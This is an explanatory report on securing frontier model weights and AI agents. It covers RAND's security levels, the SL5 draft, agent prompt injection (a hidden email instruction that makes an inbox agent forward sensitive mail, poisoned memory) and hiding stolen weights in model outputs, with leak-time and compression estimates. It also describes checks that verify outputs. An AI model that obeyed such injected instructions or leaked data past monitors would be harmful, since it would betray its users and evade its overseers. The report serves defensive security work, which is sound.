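# Protecting model weights and protecting deployed AI agents: which security investments last

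## What is being protected, and what changes when a model becomes an agent?

Companies that develop large AI models have two security problems. A model costs a great deal to train and very little to copy, so developers have to protect it from theft. Customers also now connect these models to mailboxes, code repositories and payment systems, so someone has to keep outsiders from turning a working model against its user. The two problems call for partly different spending. Nobody yet knows whether people will mostly ask AI systems questions or mostly give them tasks, and how a company should divide its money depends partly on the answer.

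### The weights, and how a provider runs them

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The result depends on the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts to improve the predictions. The code around the weights is short and useless without them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

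The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused on guarding the weights because the computing power, data and accumulated training techniques that make a model expensive all go into them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who cannot steal the weights has to assemble all of those resources again. A thief needs at most two more things, the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and the computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model works with (three English words make about four tokens). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are estimates for 2023 models, but they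 give an idea of how much less a thief would spend running a stolen model than a rival would spend training one.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. They fill terabytes, so a thief has trouble moving them unnoticed, and few people need to read the whole file for their work. An architecture is harder to contain because an engineer can simply remember it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, while its know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and memories. They add that stolen weights also reveal some of the know-how. RAND grades the protection of weights on a scale of five security levels, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states. Even a single failure is serious because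 nobody can recall a leaked copy. By RAND's count, one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked at least once, arguably twice.

Inference means running a trained model. A server splits the incoming text into tokens, converts them to numbers, and uses the weights in a long series of calculations to produce a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In a hosted service, this all happens on the provider's machines. The customer sends a bounded request, usually through a web page or an application programming interface (API, a channel for requests from other software), and gets an answer.

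Customers can use the model without having the weights, so the provider can keep the weights behind an interface that returns little besides answers. But a commercial service has to be online at all hours, as RAND points out, which limits how far the provider can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

### What turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a second program, the harness, which treats some of that text as commands. The harness gives the model a list of available tools, such as a mail client, a web browser, or a terminal. When the model's output contains a properly formed request to use one, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model's next output may be another request, and the loop continues until the job is finished or something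 stops it.

Tools that access private data need credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens, which let their holder act in another system. Many agents also have memory. A model's weights do not change between requests, so the harness saves notes in a file or database and gives them to the model in later sessions.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an agentic system as a language model combined with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The American agency CISA (2026) announced this joint guidance on 1 May on behalf of six cyber agencies in five countries. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that "agent" has no settled definition. Its working definition is a system that uses external tools to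 carry out goal-directed tasks for a user, which covers both a chat assistant that can run code and a group of agents that divide work among themselves. The exact boundary between a chatbot and an agent matters less than the parts a system has, because each part gives an attacker another target.

### One request, two routes

Take a request that either kind of system can handle: *summarise this inbox*.

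With a hosted service, the user copies forty emails into a web page and types the request. Someone who has stolen the user's password for the service could read this conversation and perhaps older ones, but could not open the mailbox. The provider's servers run the text through the weights and send the summary back to the user's screen. An intruder on those servers could do the most harm, because they hold both the weights and the text of other customers' requests. If one of the forty emails came from an attacker who hid an instruction in it, which is called prompt injection, the instruction might make the summary false or add a misleading link. Because the service has not been given a way to send mail, the harm stops at the screen unless the user acts on the summary.

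With an agent, the user pastes nothing. The route is longer:

1. **Connecting the mailbox.** The user clicks "allow" and the mail company issues a token to the agent. Whoever steals the token can get into the mailbox without going near the model.
2. **Fetching the mail.** The model requests the messages and the harness runs the mail tool. An attacker who controls the tool can return invented messages, or run malicious code wherever the tool runs.
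3. **Taking in the messages.** The harness puts the emails into the same stretch of text as the user's request. Anybody who knows the user's address can therefore put words in front of the model.
4. **Inference.** The provider's servers run the text through the weights, probably several times over, since every turn of the loop needs a fresh run. An intruder on those servers could reach what an intruder could reach before.
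5. **Acting.** The output may now contain further tool requests. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender carries hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives another, in which a phishing email gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.
6. **Remembering.** The harness saves a note for next time. If the attacker's email shaped the note, it can steer tomorrow's session even after the user has deleted the email.

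The damage an injection can do depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. The Forum observes that the same injection may have little effect on an agent in a tight sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with narrow tool permissions, but may lead to data theft if the agent can reach the whole file system and the credentials stored there. A token that permitted reading but not sending would have blocked the forwarding in step 5, but not every other way of getting the data out.

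### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security engineers usually divide their work into three objectives. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the data. Integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners intended, and that the systems do what their owners intended. Availability means that people can use the data and systems when they need them.

In its study of model weights, RAND considers only confidentiality, though it acknowledges that integrity and availability also matter. That is a defensible place to start for weights, because a company that notices its model has been altered or deleted can restore a clean copy, but a backup can't undo a theft.

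The attack on the inbox instead begins as a failure of integrity, when a stranger's text changes what the agent does, and the loss of confidentiality follows from that. If the agent had permission to delete emails, the attack could also empty the mailbox, which is a failure of availability. None of this touches the weights, so a security team that watched only for people copying them would see nothing wrong.

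### Who controls what

Several parties each control part of an agent. The *developer* trains the model. In the inbox example, a *deployer* builds an email assistant with it and offers it to the public, a *tool provider* writes the connector to the mail system, and the *user* decides which mailbox to connect. One company often fills several of these roles. The Frontier Model Forum also counts outside parties that agents deal with, such as merchants and websites.

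The Forum divides the work accordingly among developers, deployers and users. Developers can train models to resist injected instructions. Deployers can confine the agent to a sandbox, limit its access to what the task needs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs. The user's part is easy to underrate, because the Forum says the possible damage grows directly with the trust and permissions the user grants. Users vary a great deal in how well they can judge this. Protecting the weights is organisationally simpler, since it falls to whoever runs the machines that store them.

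Having so many parties also strains login systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that common login standards such as OAuth 2.0 assume that software behaves predictably and that each session has a single identity behind it. When the mail company receives a valid token with a request to forward ten messages, it has no good way to tell whether the request came from the user, a mistake by the agent, or a sentence in a stranger's email.

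### Drexler's services and agents

The distinction between services and agents is older than today's tool-using models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed starting from tasks, rather than from the picture then common among people who thought about advanced AI, of one mind-like system that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client. In his standard example, translation, the system takes in text, returns text, and is finished. It has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however much it knows about history or psychology. Drexler argued that enough such services, including the service of building new ones, could supply everything that people want from general AI, and that self-modifying agents would add risk without adding much value.

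Drexler counts stable agents built for particular tasks as services, so his distinction is not between chatbots and agents with tools. He grants that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. The inbox agent is a service on his terms because it has a bounded task and stops when the summary is done.

A bounded task is some reassurance to anyone worried about runaway goals, but it does little to protect the mailbox owner if the agent's access is broader than the task. An agent summarising this morning's mail needs to read forty messages, but its access token may let it read ten years of mail and send messages too. For security, the difference between a hosted service and an agent is therefore mainly what the system can access, and only secondarily how ambitious its goal is. Drexler recognised that access matters, and one of his warnings concerns a learning system with read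 and write access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model still fitted the facts quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected.

### The same weights, in different places

Both routes for the inbox request passed through the same weights. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an agent inherits the weaknesses of the language model at its core, and every added component can bring weaknesses of its own. A provider whose customers all switched from chat to agents tomorrow would still have to protect its weights from theft, and would also have to protect the mailboxes its agents can access. Spending on one does not automatically protect the other. A read-only mail token, for example,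 limits what an agent can do in a mailbox but does not make the weights harder to steal.

The deployment form, meaning whether people use AI mainly as hosted services or mainly as agents, is separate from where the weights are stored, though the two are easily confused. A coding agent may run on a programmer's laptop and edit files there while the weights stay in the provider's data centre. A company can also install a model on its own servers, which makes the company the provider, and let staff use it only for summaries.

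| Where the weights sit | Who must keep them secret | Used as a bounded service | Used as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's data centre | The provider | A web page summarises emails that the user pastes in | An assistant with a mailbox token sends each step to the provider's servers |
| Customer's machines | The customer, on the developer's behalf if the model is proprietary | A bank runs a summariser for its staff | The bank's agent works directly in its mail system |
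| Public download | Nobody | Anyone can host a summariser | Anyone can run an agent on their own computer |

Once a developer has published a model's weights, they are no longer secret, and RAND says guarding particular copies has no further value. Misuse of these open-weight models is also the hardest to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Developers also have options between keeping weights secret and publishing them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues for release in tiers, with each decision based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context.

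RAND's remark about public models applies only to theft. A clinic that runs a downloaded model doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it still needs to know that nobody has tampered with its copy. If the clinic lets an agent built on that model read its mail, the agent's access token is as useful to a thief as any other agent's.

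## How are model weights protected, and how well?

A provider cannot protect its weights from everybody, so it has to decide which attackers to stop. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave companies a way to make that choice explicit. It listed the ways to steal weights, sorted attackers by ability, and defined a security level for each class of attacker. Engineers and journalists still use the scale, though it is based on expert judgement rather than tests, and nobody has yet built a system that meets its top level.

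### The ways in

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an intruder closer to the weights. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

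Attack methods fall into nine categories. Four are common problems in computer security: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, misusing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server. The other five are physical entry, tampering with suppliers, access to sealed-off networks or stray signals, attacks specific to AI, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job candidates.

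Some of these methods take very little skill or money. A breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the computer still had the old version. Anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The more expensive methods depend on zero-days, flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND expects a capable attacker to hold several at any time, because attackers have repeatedly found such flaws years before anyone reported them. A state pays only once to find a flaw and can then use it on many targets, so the market price of a zero-day is a poor guide to what one more theft would cost a state that already has the flaw.

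The AI-specific category includes prompts that make a machine run an attacker's code, and distillation, which uses a model's answers to copy its abilities. RAND left out other kinds of prompt injection because it thought them less likely to contribute to weight theft.

The experts then scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with standard protections. Eight of the 38 methods looked infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that worries only about criminals can skip defenses against those eight. The scores for weaker attackers are more reliable, since the experts agreed fairly well about them and disagreed much more about states. They generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

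Strength in one category on the list does not make up for weakness in another. A company that encrypts every disk it owns can still lose the weights to an engineer who takes a bribe.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

Each of RAND's five classes of attacker has all the abilities of the class below it. The security levels are also cumulative, so a company at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

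| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack everyone indiscriminately | Login with a second factor, access logs, access limited to what each job needs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights on servers only, central management of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
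| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

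SL2 mostly involves applying well-known security practices everywhere and keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. At SL3, the company has to assume that the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a zero-day. It therefore gives fewer people access to the weights, and those people work through a small, simple program designed to make copying hard. Researchers can run the model and study its output but cannot open the weights file.

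At SL4, the most important limits have to be built into the hardware, because a state with a large stock of zero-days may be able to defeat any program. RAND also calls for confidential computing at this level. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, so somebody who controls the rest of the machine still cannot read it. The experts overwhelmingly favoured this as the next step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

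RAND defines the lower four levels by what a system can "likely" thwart, but it defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued heatedly about egress limits, which cap how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND offers the levels as a rough calibration, not a standard that an auditor could certify, so a statement that a company "is at SL3" is an informed opinion about its defences.

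### A design for the top level

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and wants that option to exist by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the group's first draft, version 0.1, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing, but do not claim that either endorses the draft. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

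Thiergart and colleagues have in mind an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and with infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Few targets would justify that effort, but the draft's primary use case might. It is an AI laboratory that is close to fully automating its own research. At that stage, they argue, a frontier model's economic value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company, more than from serving customers.

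The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to any outside network, and it supports development, training and internal use. Customers on the internet cannot reach a model inside it, so a company that also sells access to the model needs another copy that they can reach. RAND says that protecting such production copies at SL5 needs more research. The draft is therefore most useful for a laboratory's best unreleased model and does much less to protect the copy that customers chat with or run agents on.

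A researcher who wants to fine-tune the protected model (train it a little further on new examples) has to work in a Red Zone, a space built to parts of an American government standard for rooms that hold secrets. Its entrances stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person, and its shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off. She needs the highest of five staff sensitivity levels to be there without an escort, and even then she may not work alone. The company checks the backgrounds of staff at higher levels more thoroughly and monitors them more closely.

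Her instructions travel to the data centre over a link encrypted by two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Inside the sealed network, the weights are in a Weight Enclave, a smaller zone that must not extend beyond one building. Any code she wants to run there must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. The machines check the signature and run only code that is exactly what the company approved.

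The fine-tuning runs on AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations. These chips would decrypt the weights only internally and block the rest of the computer from accessing their memory, so an intruder who had taken over the host computer would find encrypted data. The connection out of the enclave can physically carry only a limited amount of data, which is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Staff who need to move more than that to another enclave have to carry it on encrypted disks or similar media.

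Companies cannot buy all of this today. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor, whereas under the draft the accelerator would control it. Commercial chip makers also do not plan for physical attacks. Even if each operation is approved, an attacker might be able to misuse several in combination. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in chips that verify the whole sequence of tasks, and in restricting work to a set of larger operations that engineers have already checked, both individually and in combination. Chip makers need years to develop such features.

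They are less sure how to vet staff. They consider their five-tier scheme the strongest version of government clearance that a private employer can manage. They leave open whether it is strong enough against a state with decades of experience in recruiting spies, and say that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. They also count a compromised AI model as an insider, but this version has no measures specific to that threat.

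The single-building rule causes a different problem if companies want to spread the training of one model over several sites, which then have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state. If the links can't, staff would have to carry the data, and training across sites may become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues mention only one workaround, a daily exchange of disks during one form of training, and they call it speculative.

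The laboratory's intake of training data may be the hardest gap to close. A model learns from text that other people wrote, and an attacker can plant material in it that corrupts the model during training or triggers bad behaviour later. Under the draft, the laboratory would hold all outside data in an isolated staging area until it passed automated screening and human review. Thiergart and colleagues admit that robust detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available defences fail against sophisticated attackers.

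Human review can't fill the gap alone. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. If that were all plain English text, at six bytes a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 50,000 working years to read it. Reviewers could read only samples and whatever automated screening had flagged. Even a laboratory with no network connection to the outside world would have to let in large amounts of strangers' text unread.

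### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, and Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council at the White House and has looked into how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She called that level well below what a company needs against a state like China (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

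ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) takes the rating as a sign that the companies can withstand conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. That is generous to a company just below SL3, which may also be vulnerable to criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, since RAND expects a system to stop those attackers only once it reaches SL3.

Anthropic had described similar limits itself in the weight-security appendix of its August 2026 Risk Report, which a security blogger reviewed in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's current protections, at a security level it defines and calls ASL-3, are meant to defend against cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The company explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that combine several new zero-days. It adds that no leading AI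 developer meets the higher standard of defending against these attackers.

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales despite their similar names, but their lists of attackers mostly match. The main difference is that RAND includes insiders at SL3, while Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders. That fits a rating of "at or just below SL3" and makes the newspaper's anonymous claim easier to believe in Anthropic's case, though it is not evidence about OpenAI.

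Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data, two-person approval for access to weights, an allowlist of programs that may run, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. As ai.rud.is points out, the published version redacts caveats on six of the ten without showing which six. Outsiders can therefore see that the measures are sensible but not how completely any one of them works. Anthropic has a reason to hide these details, since a list of exceptions would help a thief.

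Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to target. Better models are helping attackers faster than defenders are improving. As the company blocks other ways to obtain a model's abilities, through stricter customer checks and defences against distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

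OpenAI's measures are known mainly from the press. According to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI restricted knowledge of new projects to the people working on them. Staff on the model later released as o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. The company moved much of its technology onto computers with no internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked internet connections by default to protect the weights.

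Some of these steps resemble RAND's requirements for its higher levels. If the December assessments are right, the steps have not clearly raised OpenAI above SL3. These can both be true, because a company reaches a RAND level only by covering every category of attack, and a few strong measures leave other categories uncovered. According to ProtoThema, OpenAI responded to the December report by saying that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

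Every level from SL1 upwards relies on encryption. That week, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. One worry is that intelligence services are already recording encrypted traffic to read later. If they recorded weights being sent between data centres, better physical security at those sites would not help. However, they would have to wait to read the weights, and the model would be worth less by then.

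### The short record of known thefts

RAND's count of leaked frontier models is based on two cases. One of Meta's language models leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4 had leaked. According to *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report from ynet, the Financial Times report of December 2026 contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

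This offers little reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A state that had stolen weights would also have good reason to keep the theft secret and use them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Most long-running intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years. If a state had copied a leading model in 2025, the public record at the end of 2026 might be no different.

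The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a smaller incident, which Anthropic learned of from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the path had been open for several weeks. The contractors took no weights, and they got in through a supplier's platform, which Anthropic may well watch less closely than its weight servers. Still, it took an outside tip to expose them, and a foreign intelligence service would probably be harder to detect.

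Anyone who wants to give stolen weights away, sell them widely or hold them to ransom has to reveal having them. The small number of known cases is therefore mild evidence that such thieves rarely succeed. States could keep a theft secret, so the risk from them has to be estimated from what they can do and what they would gain, which is how RAND approached it.

### What isolation costs in speed

AI researchers constantly download software, bring in data, and run experiments on new models. On an isolated network, somebody has to screen or approve much of what comes in, and fewer people can access the weights. RAND warns that SL4 already reduces productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a running system.

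According to Gupta, Rosen says the protections she considers necessary could slow the development of new models. They include isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access.

Actual figures are scarce. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work, and imposed strict limits on the computers it uses for development. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how much of the delay came from any one measure. Six weeks is probably also a poor guide to what SL5 would require, because a company near SL3 has yet to make most of the expensive changes.

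RAND thinks well-designed interfaces would ease much of the conflict over access, because researchers could keep experimenting with a model without being able to copy it. But its experts differed widely on how costly the strictest measures would be and how much they would help.

A company that accepts the delay on its own also gives its competitors time to catch up. Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and served as a deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by Gupta, that the laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to". A rule that bound every laboratory would reduce the advantage of skipping isolation, at least over rivals under the same government, though isolation would still slow the work.

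## How can a model's abilities leak through the service that sells access to it?

A company that sells access to a model cannot isolate it completely, because every answer has to leave the machines that hold the weights. An intruder on those machines could hide pieces of the weights inside the answers. A dishonest customer can collect enough ordinary answers to train another model to imitate the original, without breaking in. Limiting outgoing data helps a good deal against the intruder but hardly at all against the customer.

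### How long a hidden leak takes

An intruder has to send the weights out slowly enough to escape notice. The time this takes is:

**time = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × covert data rate)**

The covert data rate is the amount of stolen data that gets past the provider each second. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fill 1 terabyte and the covert rate is 20 kilobytes a second. Leaking all the weights would take 50 million seconds, or about 579 days. If the intruder first compressed them to a sixteenth of their size, it would take about 36 days.

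Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, worked out a fuller version for a model like GPT-4, which they assumed to have 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 terabytes). Their attacker already controls a server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot walk out with a disk. The provider inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the data in normal-looking answers to fake accounts, a technique called steganography. They assumed that the attacker could run at most 200,000 accounts among 100 million daily users, and could use at most a tenth of the output for hidden data. Those upper limits give the following times:

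| What an average user receives each day | Whole file | File compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters even more than compression. One image a day multiplies a user's traffic by about 51. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model physically separate from those that produce voice and images, so that the connection out of the language model's servers only has to carry text. They also think a strict upload limit, set no higher than customers need, is one of the simplest and most effective defences.

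A slow leak also gives the provider more days to notice it. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, the attacker has about a 0.2% chance of getting the whole file out unnoticed in the text-only case, but an 83% chance with the compressed file. Better monitoring can undo much of the attacker's gain from compression. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the 83% would drop to 15%.

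The shortest times in the table are the least believable, because the calculation uses the same daily chance of detection however much the attacker sends. A real security team would probably notice heavy traffic sooner than light traffic.

### How far weights compress

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but a compressed model still has to work well and answer quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much difference this makes.

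Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When the model was compressed to the same size with a leading conventional method, it scored 23.5%, about as well as guessing. A model with random weights given the same retraining also did no better than guessing, so the retrained model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

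Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. At 14-fold compression, the 36 days in the example become about 42.

The result for a larger model was much weaker. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when the researchers compressed it to about a tenth of its size. They had retrained it on only 50 million tokens, so a thief who retrained it for longer might do better. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might withstand 160-fold compression, but they only measured how closely the restored weights matched the originals and did not fully test the model. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on a model's file staying large, but they don't show that a thief could shrink a frontier model to a sixteenth of its size and keep its frontier-level performance.

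Changing the weights offers limited protection. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another defense repeatedly transforms the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. Brown and colleagues found an easy way to undo this for one layer, though rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

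They prefer a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. A single chip can compute a watermark in a tenth of a second, and it was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, repairing the compressed model took about 800 times as much training as that, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. The owner would also need to obtain the stolen copy to read the watermark, which is unlikely if a state keeps the theft secret.

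### Checking the answers for hidden data

A provider can also look for stolen data hidden in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on how predictable those answers are. A server picks among likely tokens using numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should write almost the same answer again. Tiny rounding differences between runs leave the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. An intruder who changes an answer to carry hidden data will usually have to use tokens that an unaltered run would not have produced.

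Their check works as follows:

1. The service records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of answers and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. For every token, it estimates how likely an honest run was to choose that token with that seed.
4. It flags the unlikely ones, and the security team investigates if there are too many.

Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it because the verification server can process the whole answer in one pass instead of token by token. The server also needs to check only a small sample. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them carry stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 will pick up, on average, 1,000 of the bad ones each day.

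Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations. They calculated the most data that an attacker could hide, whatever the attacker's strategy, by choosing only among tokens the check would accept. For the 30-billion-parameter model, less than 0.5% of the output's capacity was left for hiding data. In their example, a leak that would have taken about a day takes more than 200 days with the scheme in place.

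Two adjustments make this result less impressive. First, the 200-day estimate assumes that the stolen data can't be compressed. A thief who could shrink it 16 times would need only 12.5 days. Second, the 200-fold slowdown is relative to an intruder who fills every answer with stolen data, which a much simpler filter could catch. Brown and colleagues assume the intruder can use only a tenth of the text, and cutting that to 0.5% is a 20-fold slowdown. This comparison is rough because the papers measure capacity slightly differently. However, the 0.5% is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attackers to achieve much less.

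The false alarm rate is unclear, because it is given as 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another. For every million legitimate items checked, the first rate would produce 10,000 false alarms and the second would produce 100. A security team could investigate 100 by hand, but not 10,000.

The scheme also works only if the intruder cannot control the verification server or the logs, cannot predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get data out. On its own, it detects leaks but does not stop them, although a provider could hold back answers until they pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues present it as one part of a larger defence.

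### Why the limit loosens when agents write more

The 0.5% is a share of the traffic, so the amount of data that can escape grows with the traffic:

**covert data rate = share that escapes the checks × total output**

If the same service sends 1 terabyte a day, a 0.5% share is 5 gigabytes a day, and 1 terabyte of weights takes 200 days to leak. If customers then switch from chat to agents and the service sends ten times as much text, the same checks let through 50 gigabytes a day and the leak takes 20 days. The provider has lost nine-tenths of its time to notice, even though its defences and settings haven't changed. With 16-fold compression, the 20 days fall to 30 hours.

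To get back to 200 days, the provider would have to cut the share to 0.05%. It could instead limit the total number of bytes that leave. A fixed limit does not loosen by itself, but it will eventually block answers to paying customers. Someone then has to decide whether to raise it, so the loss of security at least comes from a decision that people can question.

The tenfold increase is only an assumption, and not everything an agent writes has to leave the data centre. A coding agent working on the customer's laptop requires the provider to send out every command and file edit, but if the agent works on a machine inside the data centre, the provider may only need to send out the finished code. That leaves less traffic to check, though an agent with its own internet access needs separate limits.

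### Weights on rented hardware

Monitoring a model's answers does not protect against a thief who reads the weights directly from a machine's memory. Many providers run models in other companies' data centres, where they control the software but not the surrounding hardware. A neighbouring machine, another customer's accelerator or a device attached to the wiring might be able to copy the memory or traffic of the accelerator running the model.

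*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) is designed to make such copies useless. Standard software stores a model's weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, mostly in the order the model uses them, so even a raw copy is fairly easy to piece together. CloakLM shuffles the layers and scatters the pieces across memory, while the legitimate software keeps a map of where everything is. It also fills idle capacity on the connection to the accelerator with dummy traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over it.

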